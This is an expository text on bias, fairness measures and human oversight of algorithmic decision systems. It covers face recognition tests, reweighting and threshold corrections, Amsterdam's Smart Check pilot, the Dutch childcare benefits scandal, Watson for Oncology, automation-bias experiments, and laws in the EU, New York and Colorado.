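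Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits *Gender Shades* with prompting the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test identification programs for group differences. In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and false negative rates often by a factor of less than 3.

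### Face recognition now

A police face search compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns the images whose similarity scores reach a threshold. A false positive occurs when the person isn't in the database but the program returns somebody else. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives and false negatives tend to have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph, and poor lighting of dark skin can cause them. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, and one possible reason is that the training images included too few people from some group.

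*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, tested the program that British police use to search their national database, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police images. With no minimum similarity score for a match, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But without such a threshold, it also returns somebody when the person isn't among the images, so the laboratory tested two thresholds.

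| Group | Wrongly matched, threshold 0.8 | Correctly found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |
| White | 0.04% | 91% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women produced false positives 9.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive in the test, but the program then missed about 8 per cent of the people who were in the database, and it missed Black people most often. The stricter threshold is probably still better despite this new inequality, because a false positive can turn an innocent person into a suspect, whereas a miss leaves the police no better informed than before the search.

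Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully argued against a measure that reduced bias in facial recognition because it produced fewer potential suspects. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of the algorithm had significantly reduced the bias, and the Home Office has a replacement program that it says shows no statistically significant bias, according to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025). Yet in November 2026 police inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

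NIST tests many more programs, and the gaps between groups vary widely. For one program in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women. For another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. Part of the larger gap comes from the database, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so an East Asian woman had over three times as many chances of a false match with someone from her own group. If false matches rise in proportion to those chances, the program itself still accounts for a factor of about 60. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that NIST's September 2026 results for one-to-one comparisons also showed persistent differences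 between groups.

Buyers often want one number that summarises these differences. NIST reports the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, with lower values counting as more equal. A program with error rates of 1, 1, 1 and 8 per 10,000 in four groups scores 4.8, while one with rates of 1, 1, 8 and 8 scores 2.8. The second appears fairer, although it is no better for any group and eight times worse for one. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single measure reliable for this purpose, so buyers should ask for each group's error rate.

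### Small groups and missing records

The British results also show that a group's error rate can be based on very little data. In the Cognitec test, the rate for Black people was nearly 140 times the rate for White people. But the laboratory ran only 3,914 searches for people missing from the database, so the White rate of 0.04 per cent represents only one or two errors. One more error for White people would have cut the ratio by at least a third. There is strong evidence that the rates differ, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

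Even if a test of $n$ independent people finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The test included 60 Black women and found no false matches among them at the stricter threshold, so up to 5 per cent of Black women might still be prone to one. Counting searches instead of women would give a lower limit, but searches using several photographs of the same woman are not independent.

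The National Physical Laboratory also tested a program that scans crowds for people on a watchlist. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) recorded three false alerts at a threshold of 55, for an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. The difference between groups was not statistically significant. White people made up 168 of the 401 volunteers, so if everyone had the same risk, all three false alerts would involve people who were not white about one time in five. Three false alerts are too few to distinguish between no difference and a large one. At a threshold of 50, the program produced more false alerts and the difference became statistically significant.

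The laboratory judged the program equitable at 55 and not equitable at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. A rule that passes any program without a statistically significant difference between groups is easier to pass in a small test than in a large one, although this test was large for this kind of work. Police records don't solve the problem either. Of 2,077 alerts from London's live face recognition in 2024–25, 2,067 were correct, according to the UK Parliament's research office, POST. That is an excellent average, but ten errors are too few for a reliable comparison between groups.

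Auditors also need to know who belongs to which group. Cleary had to piece together students' race from an admissions office, a list kept by the civil rights organisation NAACP and class photographs. NIST lacks detailed records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead and chooses countries with little recent migration from other continents. That works for comparing programs but could miss differences among people born in Britain or the United States.

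People have good reasons to be wary of telling an institution their ethnic origin, and European data protection law forbids processing it unless an exception applies. But without this information, nobody can check for discrimination like that practised at St George's. One compromise is to keep it in a separate file that is available to auditors but not to the people or programs making decisions.

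### Correcting the data, the training or the decision

Builders can intervene before, during or after training. Before training, they can reweight the examples so that group and label are no longer related. In a scheme from Kamiran and Calders (2012), each example with group $a$ and label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

Suppose an employer's records cover 600 men, of whom it hired 300, and 400 women, of whom it hired 100. The overall hiring rate is 40 per cent. If sex and hiring were unrelated, the employer would have hired 160 women, so each hired woman gets a weight of 160/100, or 1.6. Rejected women and hired men each get 0.8, and rejected men get 1.2. In the weighted data, both sexes have a hiring rate of 40 per cent.

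Reweighting works with almost any kind of model and doesn't require data on anyone's sex when the model makes a decision. But it assumes that the difference between groups in the records is unfair. If one group actually has a disease more often, making the rates equal will make the model underestimate that group's risk. A model fitted to balanced data can also still have unequal error rates.

During training, builders can add a constraint, such as minimising the total error while keeping the gap in false positive rates below two percentage points. Another option is adversarial training, which uses a second network $g$ that tries to identify a person's group from the features computed by the main model $h$:

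$$\min_h \max_g \;\bigl[L_{\text{task}}(h) - \lambda L_{\text{group}}(g, h)\bigr]$$

The second network is trained to minimize its own loss, $L_{\text{group}}$. The main model is trained to predict the outcome accurately while making that loss large, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy it can lose in doing so. If the second network does no better than chance, the features probably contain little information about the group. The method can also remove information that doctors would want to keep. Age, for example, affects both how a chest looks on an X-ray and which diseases are likely. Worst-group training, such as group DRO, also belongs to this family.

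The simplest correction after training is to give each group its own threshold. In the invented example above, one group had a false positive rate of 43 per cent and the other 29 per cent. Suppose a court raises the threshold for the first group until its rate is also 29 per cent, and 65 per cent of the people still flagged go on to reoffend. The number of people wrongly flagged falls by about 87, from 260 to 173, but the number of reoffenders correctly flagged also falls by about 68, from 390 to 322. Two defendants with the same score can now get different decisions because of their group, and a flag no longer indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

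Group thresholds take little work and require no retraining, but the program needs a record of each person's group. Face recognition systems normally use a single threshold because, according to NIST, they usually can't adjust it for the person in the photograph. Classifying each person's sex and ethnicity first would add another source of error. *Gender Shades* found that programs classifying sex made errors most often for darker-skinned women.

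### When the law forbids a correction

American employers can't set different thresholds for different groups on hiring tests. From 1981 the US Employment Service compared each job applicant's test score only with those of the applicant's own ethnic group, a practice called race-norming. Someone at the 80th percentile among Black applicants was treated like someone at the 80th percentile among white applicants, even if their raw scores differed. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that the practice began without public debate and became highly controversial by the mid-1980s. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it by forbidding employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

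Reweighting and constraints are easier to defend, since everyone faces the same model and cut-off, but they may still carry legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven had broken the law by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The city had feared a lawsuit over the exam, but the court held that it needed strong evidence that it would have lost. A builder who changes a model before it scores anyone is in a better position than New Haven was, but an employer would be wise to keep evidence of the problem the change was meant to fix.

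The 1991 ban applies to employment tests. Hospitals have more freedom to correct a diagnostic program, and researchers have tested corrections extensively on medical images.

### Fairness at a new hospital

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a correction made at one hospital still works at another. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. The models covered four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and race and sex together). Some had ordinary training, and others used one of five methods for improving fairness or generalisation, including resampling, worst-group training and adversarial training.

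Yang and colleagues focused on missed illness, since a screening program does most harm when it sends sick people away. With ordinary training, the rate of missed illness differed by as much as 30 percentage points between age groups. The models' internal features also contained a lot of information about patients' age, sex and race, and models with more of this information tended to have larger gaps between groups. For the task of recognising a healthy X-ray, the correlation between the amount of age information and the size of the gap between age groups was 0.82. One would expect this correlation if the models were using age as a shortcut, though it doesn't prove that they were.

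In Boston, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Worst-group and adversarial training could close it with little loss of overall accuracy. But when models recognised healthy X-rays, the same conflict arose as with COMPAS. Models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, so a stated probability was more trustworthy for some groups than for others.

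Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other collections. The models that were most accurate in Boston were generally the most accurate elsewhere, but the same was often not true of fairness. Across the 16 combinations of task and grouping, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five, weakly positive in three, and more strongly positive in eight. It reached 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age. So a correction sometimes carries over very well, but a hospital can't assume that it will.

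A model that treats groups equally on one set of data can treat them unequally on another, even if nobody changes the model. One model learned to recognise healthy X-rays at Stanford, where it wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which opened a gap of about three points.

The models whose features contained the least information about patients' groups were often the fairest at new hospitals. Builders can use this to choose between models when they have no data from the hospital where the model will be used. But it is a tendency across many models, so a hospital should also compare error rates between groups of its own patients before relying on one. Many hospitals would struggle to do this for race. Of the six X-ray collections in the study, only those from Boston and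 Stanford recorded it.

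## Testing, monitoring and oversight in use

A hospital can check a system in use by comparing its error rates between groups of the hospital's own patients. Other controls start before the system makes its first real decision and continue until someone switches it off.

### What each control can catch

The easiest control to put in place is a written statement of intended use, which sets out what the system is for, which cases it covers and when staff should not rely on it. If staff read it, it can stop a clinic from using a model built for adults on children. An honest statement would also have made it harder for staff at St George's to remain unaware that their admissions program penalised non-European names.

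External validation means testing a system on data from a place or time that played no part in building it. It can show that a model works much worse elsewhere, as the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model did. But it normally uses stored records, which can be more complete than live ones. In a silent trial, the system runs on real cases as they arrive and records its predictions without showing them to staff. This might reveal that a blood result the model needs usually arrives an hour too late, but it can't show how staff will respond to the predictions.

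In a staged release, staff act on the system's output for a small number of cases first. If a serious failure happens in a share $r$ of cases, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ cases is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

A failure that affects one case in 1,000 has only a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a first stage of 100 cases, but a 95 per cent chance of appearing in 3,000. Small stages therefore catch common problems but miss rare ones, so checks have to continue after full release.

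| Control after release | Can catch | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring inputs and predictions | A broken instrument, a new kind of applicant, a jump in the share of people flagged | A change in what the same inputs mean |
| Monitoring outcomes | Falling accuracy, gaps between groups | Errors in cases whose outcome nobody records |
| Appeal | A wrong fact or an unreasonable decision about one person | Errors the person doesn't know about or benefits from |
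| Incident reporting | A rare failure that recurs at several sites | Failures that nobody recognised |

Shutting down a system limits the harm, but another control must first find the problem. Shutdown works best if the organisation has decided in advance what results would justify it and who can order it. Staff must also be able to do the work without the system.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

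Monitoring outcomes is the most informative of these controls and often the hardest to carry out. A hospital knows within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid a loan. The bank could get an earlier warning by tracking missed payments in the first three months, but these are only a proxy for default.

Some outcomes are never observed. If a welfare office investigates only the applications that a model flags, it learns how many flags were wrong but not how many errors the model missed. The usual remedy is to investigate a random sample of the rest. Suppose the model leaves 1,440 applications unflagged, and the office investigates 100 of them and finds 3 with serious errors. The best estimate is that the model missed about 43, but the true number could plausibly be from 9 to 122. A larger sample would narrow the range but would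 require investigating more people whom nobody suspects.

### Building and correcting Smart Check

Amsterdam used most of these controls on Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city disclosed the model's code and ran tests on its data for Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the history in more detail.

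Investigators in Amsterdam can demand an applicant's bank statements, call them in for a meeting or visit their home. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of their investigations of applications. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people, find more errors and treat groups more fairly than its caseworkers did.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model like the later one for pneumonia. Its builders fitted it to about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

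Lighthouse calculated these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. The choice is easy to defend, but that measure understates the problem for honest applicants. It shows non-Dutch applicants as 29 per cent worse off, but among applicants who needed no investigation, the non-Dutch were 70 per cent more likely than the Dutch to get one. The measures differ because caseworkers had judged about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch. If the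 model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of each group, an honest applicant's risk of investigation would still have been 34 per cent for the non-Dutch and 26 per cent for the Dutch.

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this was close to a silent trial. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

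The city corrected the model by reweighting the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse among those who had not needed investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. In internal tests, it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

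The correction dealt only with nationality. Lighthouse found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, had warned that balancing two large groups could leave smaller ones, such as migrant women, worse off.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 the city began using Smart Check on real applications, and the model processed nearly 1,600. The team had decided in advance that the model had to treat groups fairly and select cases better than caseworkers did, and it failed both tests. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had but was not noticeably better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants.

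The model flagged too many applicants because more than half of the cases in its training data were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of ordinary applicants. If the share of cases worth investigating was 50 per cent in the training data and 7 per cent in reality, the usual correction for base rates turns a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9 per cent. Lighthouse thought the city could have solved this by raising the threshold.

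The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of them. A 22 per cent difference would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The actual figures may have been more conclusive, but a pilot of this size can easily be too small to show whether a modest bias is real, let alone whether a correction has worked.

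The accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse reports that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city could not compare the two on the same applicants.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months for testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with such bias. In March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to drop the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

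Stopping was reasonable, since the model had met neither of its aims, and the small pilot limited the number of people it could harm. But Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision "a bit like no decision". The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

### The childcare benefits scandal

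Amsterdam was so careful partly because of what the Dutch tax authorities had done with childcare benefits. In 2013 they adopted a self-learning model to select applications supposedly more likely to contain errors or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that enforcement and penalties were already harsh. The model used nationality as a risk factor. An official reviewed each high-scoring case by hand but got no information about why the score was high.

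Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The model caused only part of this harm. People wrote the rules under which officials demanded the money back, often a whole year's benefit because of a small error. A fairer model would have spread the same harsh treatment more evenly. But the authorities had none of the checks that stopped Smart Check within months. They did not publish the model, test it for bias before release or give parents an explanation they could use to appeal.

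### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology shows why a system needs outside validation even when leading specialists train it. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, and sold it to hospitals in several countries. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into recommended, worth considering and to be avoided. Sloan Kettering specialists had trained it, so its advice reflected how they would treat the patient.

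*Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice with the decisions of a panel of doctors in Bengaluru, India, on 638 breast cancer cases. The study counted agreement when the panel's choice was among the treatments Watson listed as recommended or worth considering. The published agreement rate was 93 per cent, but the panel's original decisions had matched only 73 per cent of the time. The rest came from a second review, which the researchers carried out to account for newer treatments. Although the panel did not know Watson's advice, it reviewed only the cases where the two had disagreed, so the review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

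Results elsewhere varied widely by type of cancer. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared Watson's advice with the treatment of 362 patients in China, the advice matched the treatment in 96 per cent of ovarian cancers but only 12 per cent of stomach cancers. Doctors in East Asia see far more stomach cancer than American doctors do and often treat it with S-1, a drug that is not standard in the United States. The low agreement on stomach cancer therefore does not show that either the doctors' treatment or Watson's advice was wrong.

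None of these studies could show whether patients would have lived longer if their doctors had followed Watson's advice. As with PUFF, agreement with doctors doesn't prove that the advice is right. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe recommendations by Watson and its training on a small number of invented patients instead of real records. IBM sold much of its health-data business in 2022.

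### Do people catch the errors?

Smart Check, the childcare model and Watson all left the final decision to a person. Smart Check's official Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists three employees who would handle a flagged case in turn, as well as training against "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. Experiments suggest such safeguards help less than hoped.

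In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, they noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid. The gauges were accurate throughout, so the students with the aid had stopped checking them as carefully.

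Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

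Explaining a model's output to users is a common remedy with disappointing results. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians short cases to diagnose. With no help, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by about 11 points. Adding images that showed which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model recovered only 2 of those points, a gain that could have been due to chance.

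Language models can cause the same problem, even among people trained to use them. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered checking its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group received correct advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The group given correct advice scored 85 per cent, and the group given errors scored 73. The trial was small, and its model is now several generations old. But a better model could make people less careful, because they would see fewer mistakes. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the research, cites earlier work suggesting that high accuracy adds to automation bias. It also raises the concern that human reviewers end up taking the blame for systems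 they barely control.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people accepted wrong advice from an AI less often if they had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer may be tempted to drop them. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that people agreed with a language model less often, and answered more questions correctly, when it expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"). People would presumably answer fewer questions correctly if the model expressed uncertainty when it was right.

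An organisation can also test whether its reviewers catch errors. Airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to see whether staff notice them, and a welfare office could do the same with wrong recommendations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the choice regulators face between checklists, which are cheap but may not show that oversight works, and such experiments, which cost much more.

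### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. A system like Smart Check would probably be high-risk. Training data for these systems must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must look for harmful biases and correct them. The system must stay appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and the provider must monitor it after release and report serious incidents. The Act can cover learned models and expert systems, and its new list of codes for inspection bodies has an entry for expert systems. It is not meant to cover simpler programs that only carry out operations using rules written entirely by people.

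The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Given the experiments, awareness of automation bias is the weakest of these requirements. The doctors in Pakistan had been taught to check AI output and still made more mistakes.

These duties do not yet apply. The EU had planned to start most of them in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have raised the cost of complying. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant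 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare model that a city starts using in mid-2027 could therefore run for three years before it has to comply.

The same regulation now lets developers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that anonymised or artificial data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This partly addresses the difficulty auditors have in detecting bias when they don't know who belongs to which group.

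Existing discrimination law mostly covers protected characteristics such as sex and ethnic origin. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe Dutch insurers that charged drivers more if their house number included a letter, as in 4A. This may be unfair, but a house number is not a protected characteristic.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing a narrower law in July 2023. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

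$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{highest group's selection rate}}$$

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8, as a rule of thumb, as evidence of a harmful difference. The city requires employers to report the ratio but doesn't require any particular result.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, although nearly all of these companies use software to track applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers a tool, so an outsider can't tell whether a company with no audit on record is exempt or is ignoring the law.

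Most published audits show no ratios that would suggest a violation, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because audits leave out the many applicants who don't state their sex or race. In the example above, suppose another 40 women had not given their sex and the tool advanced 8 of them. The true rate for women would be 48 in 140, and their ratio would be 0.69 instead of 0.8.

For tools that score applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but the standard deviation is 20 per cent smaller in the second group. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. A cut-off that admits 10 per cent of the first group admits only about 5.5 per cent of the second, a ratio of 0.55.

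Employers can therefore satisfy the law with an audit that reveals little about how they use the tool. Critics call this "audit washing". Enforcement has also been weak. New York State's Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

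### Colorado's law and the Workday case

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, called the original "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The replacement drops the requirement that companies take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

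The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) relies on disclosure and appeal. From 1 January 2027, developers must tell the organisations that use their systems about each system's purpose, known limitations and inappropriate uses. Someone who loses a job, loan or benefit partly because of such a system must get a plain explanation within 30 days. They can correct wrong facts and ask for a review by a person with the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must look at the evidence and not "default to the system output".

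On paper, that is a better standard than just having a person involved. But the company has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The law also exempts some fraud-prevention technology, which might include an American Smart Check. People may also not trust appeals. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions.

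American courts are also considering whether the company that sells a hiring tool is responsible for its effects. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its systems rejected him. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

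The case matters for testing because a seller can detect patterns that no single employer can. If a tool rejects slightly too many older applicants at each of 500 small companies, each company may have too few applicants to detect this, but the seller could pool the results.

### The cost of checking

Businesses objected that Colorado's original law would be expensive, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears that technology companies would avoid the state. The concern about expense has some basis. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, a model it later abandoned, plus €35,000 on consultants. That is over €330 for each application in the pilot, and a small town could not afford a similar project.

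But the cost was modest compared with the €2.4 million a year that the city had expected Smart Check to save, and tiny compared with the billions of euros in compensation that the Dutch state has had to pay over the childcare scandal. If an organisation can't pay for such checks, it probably can't afford to use a system that makes such serious decisions.

A deeper objection is that even thorough checks can legitimise a system that nobody should have built. De Zwart thought that Amsterdam had used every tool of responsible AI on "fundamentally a bad idea". Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggested that it might be better to prevent fraud. De Zwart asked why the city did not build a model to find people entitled to welfare who had never applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but a wrong flag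 might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a search of someone's bank statements.
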